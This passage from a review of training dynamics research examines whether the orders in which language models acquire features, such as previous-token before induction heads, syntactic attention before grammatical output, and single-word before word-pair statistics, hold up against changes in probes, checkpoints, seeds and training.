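Comparing the best groups somewhat favors POLCA, because it forms groups separately for each direction and so has more chances to find a pure one. But one of its first two directions already produced a group in which 90% of tokens involved a carry, so the result doesn't depend on searching every direction.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with grammatical descriptions, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some changed suddenly along one weight direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. This evidence is weaker, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels partly by hand and had no known skills to check them against. They also note that the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy computation, and they tested it only on small models. A sudden change along one direction also need not produce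 a sudden change in behavior, because other directions can cancel it or smooth it out.

Averaging can change the order of emergence as well as the shape of a learning curve. Suppose 60% of the examples for one feature are learned at step 500 and the other 40% at step 20,000, while all the examples for a second feature are learned at step 5,000. The first feature emerges first if the threshold is 50% of examples learned, but the second does if the threshold is 70%. *Subspace Chronicles* found a milder case within part of speech, where nouns kept improving after the other classes had leveled off.

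Averaging over layers can produce a date at which little happened. In Pythia-1B, the token-frequency probe improved fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five of the 14 layers that Wang and colleagues could date, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. An unweighted average of those 13 layers on a log scale would be about step 250, which is in neither interval. Their published average also falls between the two groups. It weights layers by their Concept Energy, so even the decodability date depends partly on the energy measure. For this feature, giving two dates and the number of layers for each would describe the model better than giving one date.

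## Evidence that some orders belong to the model

Some measured orders are not artifacts, even though the choice of probe or dictionary, the saved checkpoints and the rule for dating a feature's emergence can each change an order. The clearest cases are those in which the model computes one feature from another.

### When one feature needs another

If a model can compute B only from A, then B can't work before A does, so their true emergence dates satisfy $t_A \le t_B$ however they are measured. The measured order can still be wrong, because the gap may be small enough for measurement errors to reverse it. The argument also doesn't apply if the model has a way to compute B without A.

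The best-known example involves two kinds of attention head. Suppose a text contains the name "Petra Novak" and later "Petra" again, and that "Petra" and "Novak" are each a single token. In an early layer, a previous-token head records in the hidden state at "Novak" that "Petra" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Petra" uses this information to attend to "Novak" and makes that token more probable as the next one. Without the previous-token head, the hidden state at "Novak" would hold no record of what preceded it.

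Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using distant context. They tested the link by giving attention heads direct access to the previous token. One-layer models, which can't normally form this circuit, then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. This would be expected if induction normally can't form until previous-token information is available.

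Later work on Pythia supports the timing. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyPythias* that Olsson and colleagues dated the change to about 2.5 billion tokens, and that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found induction heads and several other circuits forming in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000), regardless of model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it sees 400 preceding tokens instead of 50. In Pythia, this benefit starts to grow around step 2,000.

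These dates are only for induction. The evidence that previous-token heads form first comes from the mechanism, the architecture experiment and the crosscoder latents of Ge and colleagues, in which previous-token latents also appeared before induction latents. Their induction latents mostly appeared after step 10,000, well after the induction heads form, so the methods give different dates but the same order.

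Dependence between tasks is weaker evidence when it comes from the design of a test than when it comes from a known mechanism. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. These 22 exceptions occurred even though exact-match scoring tends to delay composites.

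All three complete reversals involve finding a first letter. The component task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. A model might learn to handle single words before phrases, in which case the composites never depended on the ability that the component task measured.

### Suppressing syntax during training

Chen and colleagues tested a dependence by changing how models train. They pretrained BERT models from three random seeds and measured how closely attention follows grammar. In "ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests". For each attention head, they guessed that a word depends on whichever word shares the most attention with it. They picked the best head for each type of dependency and calculated the share of words linked correctly. This method needs no trained classifier, but choosing the best heads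 requires dependency labels.

In all three runs, this score rose abruptly at the start of a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply later in the same drop.

By itself, this order doesn't show that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern. The first date comes from inside the model and the second from its outputs, so a slow readout could produce the same gap. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

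$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss for predicting masked words. The sum runs over pairs of words with a direct grammatical link, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between them in any head, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes such attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, with standard errors for BLiMP:

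| Attention between linked words | Loss on masked words | Language understanding (GLUE) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Penalized until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Penalizing the attention throughout training removed the two abrupt rises and lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points. By step 300,000 the difference was 13 points (0.62 against 0.75). The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words, so the drop in BLiMP accuracy could reflect general damage. That is less likely because the rewarded models had a much higher loss than the penalized one, but their BLiMP accuracy didn't fall.

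Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalized models kept a good deal of grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of it. Each of the two differences is also slightly less than twice its standard error, with three runs per setting.

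The penalty may not be specific to syntax. Words with a grammatical link are often close together, and the penalized models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from poorer use of local context. A useful control would be to penalize attention between nearby words that have no grammatical link.

The timing results are the most direct evidence about order. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at step 3,000, the attention pattern appeared sooner and rose more sharply than in normal training. As they kept the penalty on longer, the rise came later and grew weaker until it disappeared. They report that when they moved the attention change to different points in training, the BLiMP rise consistently came after it. A readout delay alone wouldn't explain why moving one event moves the other.

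In the rewarded runs, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attention score leveled off, which suggests that grammatical ability needs only a minimum amount of syntactic attention. If all 25 finished MultiBERTs models were above that minimum, that could also explain why those with more syntactic attention did no better on BLiMP.

The experiment also shows that changing how a model is trained can change an order. In normal training, BERT's predictions seemed to improve at the same time for short and long stretches of context, perhaps because checkpoints were too sparse to separate them. With the penalty, predictions from the longest stretches improved first, then those from shorter ones.

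This is good evidence that syntactic attention emerges before grammatical output in BERT. But both are part of syntax, so the result doesn't show whether syntax emerges before semantics.

### From single words to longer sequences

Researchers can read some orders from a model's predictions without a probe or dictionary. Chang and Bergen found that language models first predict words by their overall frequency and then by the preceding word. Chang and colleagues extended this sequence to five words in their GPT-2-style runs.

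The first stages are visible in the text these models output. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained "of the first", and by step 10,000 most completions were coherent sentences. Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates the early repetition. If one token is twice as probable as another, the model produces it about ten times as often at this temperature.

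*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* tested the sequence much more widely, using 1,418 checkpoints and about 78,000 words in context. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included transformers, the recurrent model RWKV and Mamba. The study compared each model's predictions with word-sequence frequencies from its own training data. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, and the matches with longer sequences peaked later. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. Belrose and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in Pythia using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions.

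The way these models learn gives a reason to expect single words first. Suppose the training text follows context $c$ with token $v$ a fraction $f(v|c)$ of the time, while the model predicts $v$ with probability $p_v$ in every context. The average gradient pushes the logit of $v$ in proportion to

$$f(v|c) - p_v = \underbrace{f(v) - p_v}_{\text{same in every context}} + \underbrace{f(v|c) - f(v)}_{\text{averages to zero over contexts}},$$

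where $f(v)$ is the token's overall frequency. All examples push the first part in the same direction, and the model can learn it without telling contexts apart. It can learn the second part only when its hidden states distinguish contexts. This is a simplification, since training changes weights and not logits directly, but nothing in it is specific to transformers.

The order of emergence is more stable than the step or token count at which each stage occurs. In the runs by Chang and colleagues, models matched single-word frequencies most closely near step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. According to Fehlauer and colleagues, Pythia models start to move away from single-word frequencies around step 256, after 537 million tokens. Pythia therefore reached this point in about a quarter of the steps but with 16 times as much text.

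The architecture study also measured how close each word was in meaning to its context, but the timing of this result depended on which word vectors were used. With vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, the match between this similarity and the model's predictions peaked at about the same time as the match with single-word frequencies. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, it peaked at about the same time as the match with three-word sequences. This is probably because the Common Crawl similarities are much more strongly correlated with word frequency (about 0.68 against 0.35). The order for word sequences is therefore robust, but the date for semantics is uncertain, even though both come from the same predictions and checkpoints.

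### How much word frequency explains

Chang and colleagues tested what determines when a model learns to predict a token in context. Token frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in when tokens were learned. Adding five more predictors, including the context's length and the token's part of speech, raised this only to 78%.

Part of speech contributed only 1.4 percentage points, but that may understate its role. Function words are common, and the analysis entered frequency first, so it attributed anything the two explain together to frequency. Even after the analysis accounted for frequency and the other predictors, nouns came later than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which is consistent with the order Chiang and colleagues found in ALBERT's outputs.

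Some of the early dates come from the dating rule, which measures each token's progress against its own minimum surprisal and so gave early dates to some tokens that the models hardly learned. Of 122 tokens that had some of the earliest dates despite being very unlikely given the previous four tokens, 96% never improved on chance surprisal by more than 5%.

Frequency can also help explain why models learn single words before longer phrases. A pair of words can't occur more often than either of its members, so a model usually sees fewer examples of each longer phrase. Frequency is a property of the training data, not of the measurement, so this explanation doesn't make the order an artifact. But the order might change with different data. Pretraining on text with altered frequencies would test this.

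Token-level features come before grammatical categories, and dependence explains this order more easily than frequency does. A language model receives tokens as input and has to compute all syntactic information from them, so information about tokens must be available first. But this is also true of an untrained network, so we can't infer much about learning from it.

Comparing outputs is more informative. Pythia models approximate word frequencies by about step 256, while simple subject–verb agreement first appears in their outputs between steps 512 and 2,000. The gap is smaller in the hidden states. Wang and colleagues found that agreement became decodable in Pythia-410M at step 297 on average, so part of the gap in outputs may come from the readout.

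### Seeds, sizes and model families

Repeating a run with different random seeds shows whether an order arose by chance. It doesn't show whether the measurement method produced the order, because a biased probe will usually have the same bias in every run.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The starting weights and data order varied by seed, but all runs used the same learning-rate schedule and saved checkpoints at the same steps. They then probed the models on seven of the linguistic tasks from *Subspace Chronicles*. Scores on both syntactic and semantic tasks began to improve around step 1,000, and most had leveled off by step 10,000. The subspaces that the probes used changed fastest around step 2,000, near the end of warmup, and then settled as the learning rate fell. A different schedule might therefore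 shift the timing of these changes in every seed.

F1 curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, calculated by joining the curves for all tasks. If every task improves over the same period, this correlation will be high even when two tasks swap places in the order. The results therefore show that linguistic information becomes decodable at a similar time across seeds and sizes, but they give little support to the claim that syntax emerges before semantics.

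Another analysis found the same order in most training runs, even though the timing varied. Van der Wal and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states, based on statistics of the weights such as their norm. All runs passed through the states in the same order, except for two 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in the loss. The first transition came at step 5,000 on average in the smallest models (standard deviation 700) and at step 18,000 in the other eight 410-million-parameter runs (standard deviation 22,600). However, these states describe weights and don't correspond to linguistic features.

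The dates at which models learn individual tokens are fairly reproducible. In the five runs by Chang and colleagues, these dates had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models.

Models can still pass through the same stages and end up with different predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues compared five seeds at each Pythia size. Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds' predictions became more alike as they all approached word frequencies. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as the models started to use context. After that, the seeds of larger models slowly converged again, but those of the smallest didn't. On rare tokens, the seeds' predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

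*What do Language Models Learn and When?* makes the broadest comparison of model families. Copying and simple coreference usually came early, followed by changes of letter case and word form, then translation, and finally harder and composite tasks. With a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy, OLMo-2 1B had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B but only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B. Similar size seems to matter more here than shared family, possibly because small models fail at many of the same tasks, which raises the correlation.

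With relative thresholds, the correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.50 to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.08. Some agreement therefore remains on average, but not between every pair.

### Tests of the main orders

The table compares four commonly claimed orders and the one that Chen and colleagues tested. "No known test" means none of the studies discussed here changed that condition while checking the order.

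| Order | Instrument | Checkpoints | Seeds and models | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before syntax | Survived with crosscoders and outputs. Almost guaranteed for probes, because tokens are the input. | Early Pythia checkpoints separate word frequencies from agreement in the outputs. | The word-frequency stage repeats across seeds. Crosscoders give a similar order in Pythia and OLMo. | Changing the readout's learning rate moves some output dates, but its effect on this order is unknown. |
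| Syntax before semantics | Failed as a general claim. Probes put syntax first in RoBERTa, show similar timing in ALBERT and Pythia, and put sentiment before syntax in OLMo-2 1B, where word cues may explain the result. | No known test. Wide spacing could hide a short gap. | Probe curves repeat across Pythia seeds but show little gap between the two. | No known test. |
| Previous-token before induction | Survived with crosscoder latents, and follows from the standard circuit. | No known test. | Induction heads form in the same range across Pythia sizes. No known test of the order across seeds. | Survived. Direct access to the previous token made the improvement linked to induction come earlier. |
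| Single-word before word-pair statistics | Survived with correlations, divergence and generated text. | Survived on smooth and doubling schedules. MultiBERTs checkpoints start too late to test it. | Survived across seeds, sizes, datasets and three architectures. | Survived different training recipes, though the dates moved. No known test with altered word frequencies. |
| Syntactic attention before grammatical output | Survived with continuous scores. | The two are tied in MultiBERTs because the first trained checkpoint is too late. | Survived in three BERT seeds. No known test in GPT-type models. | Survived when temporary penalties moved the attention change. |
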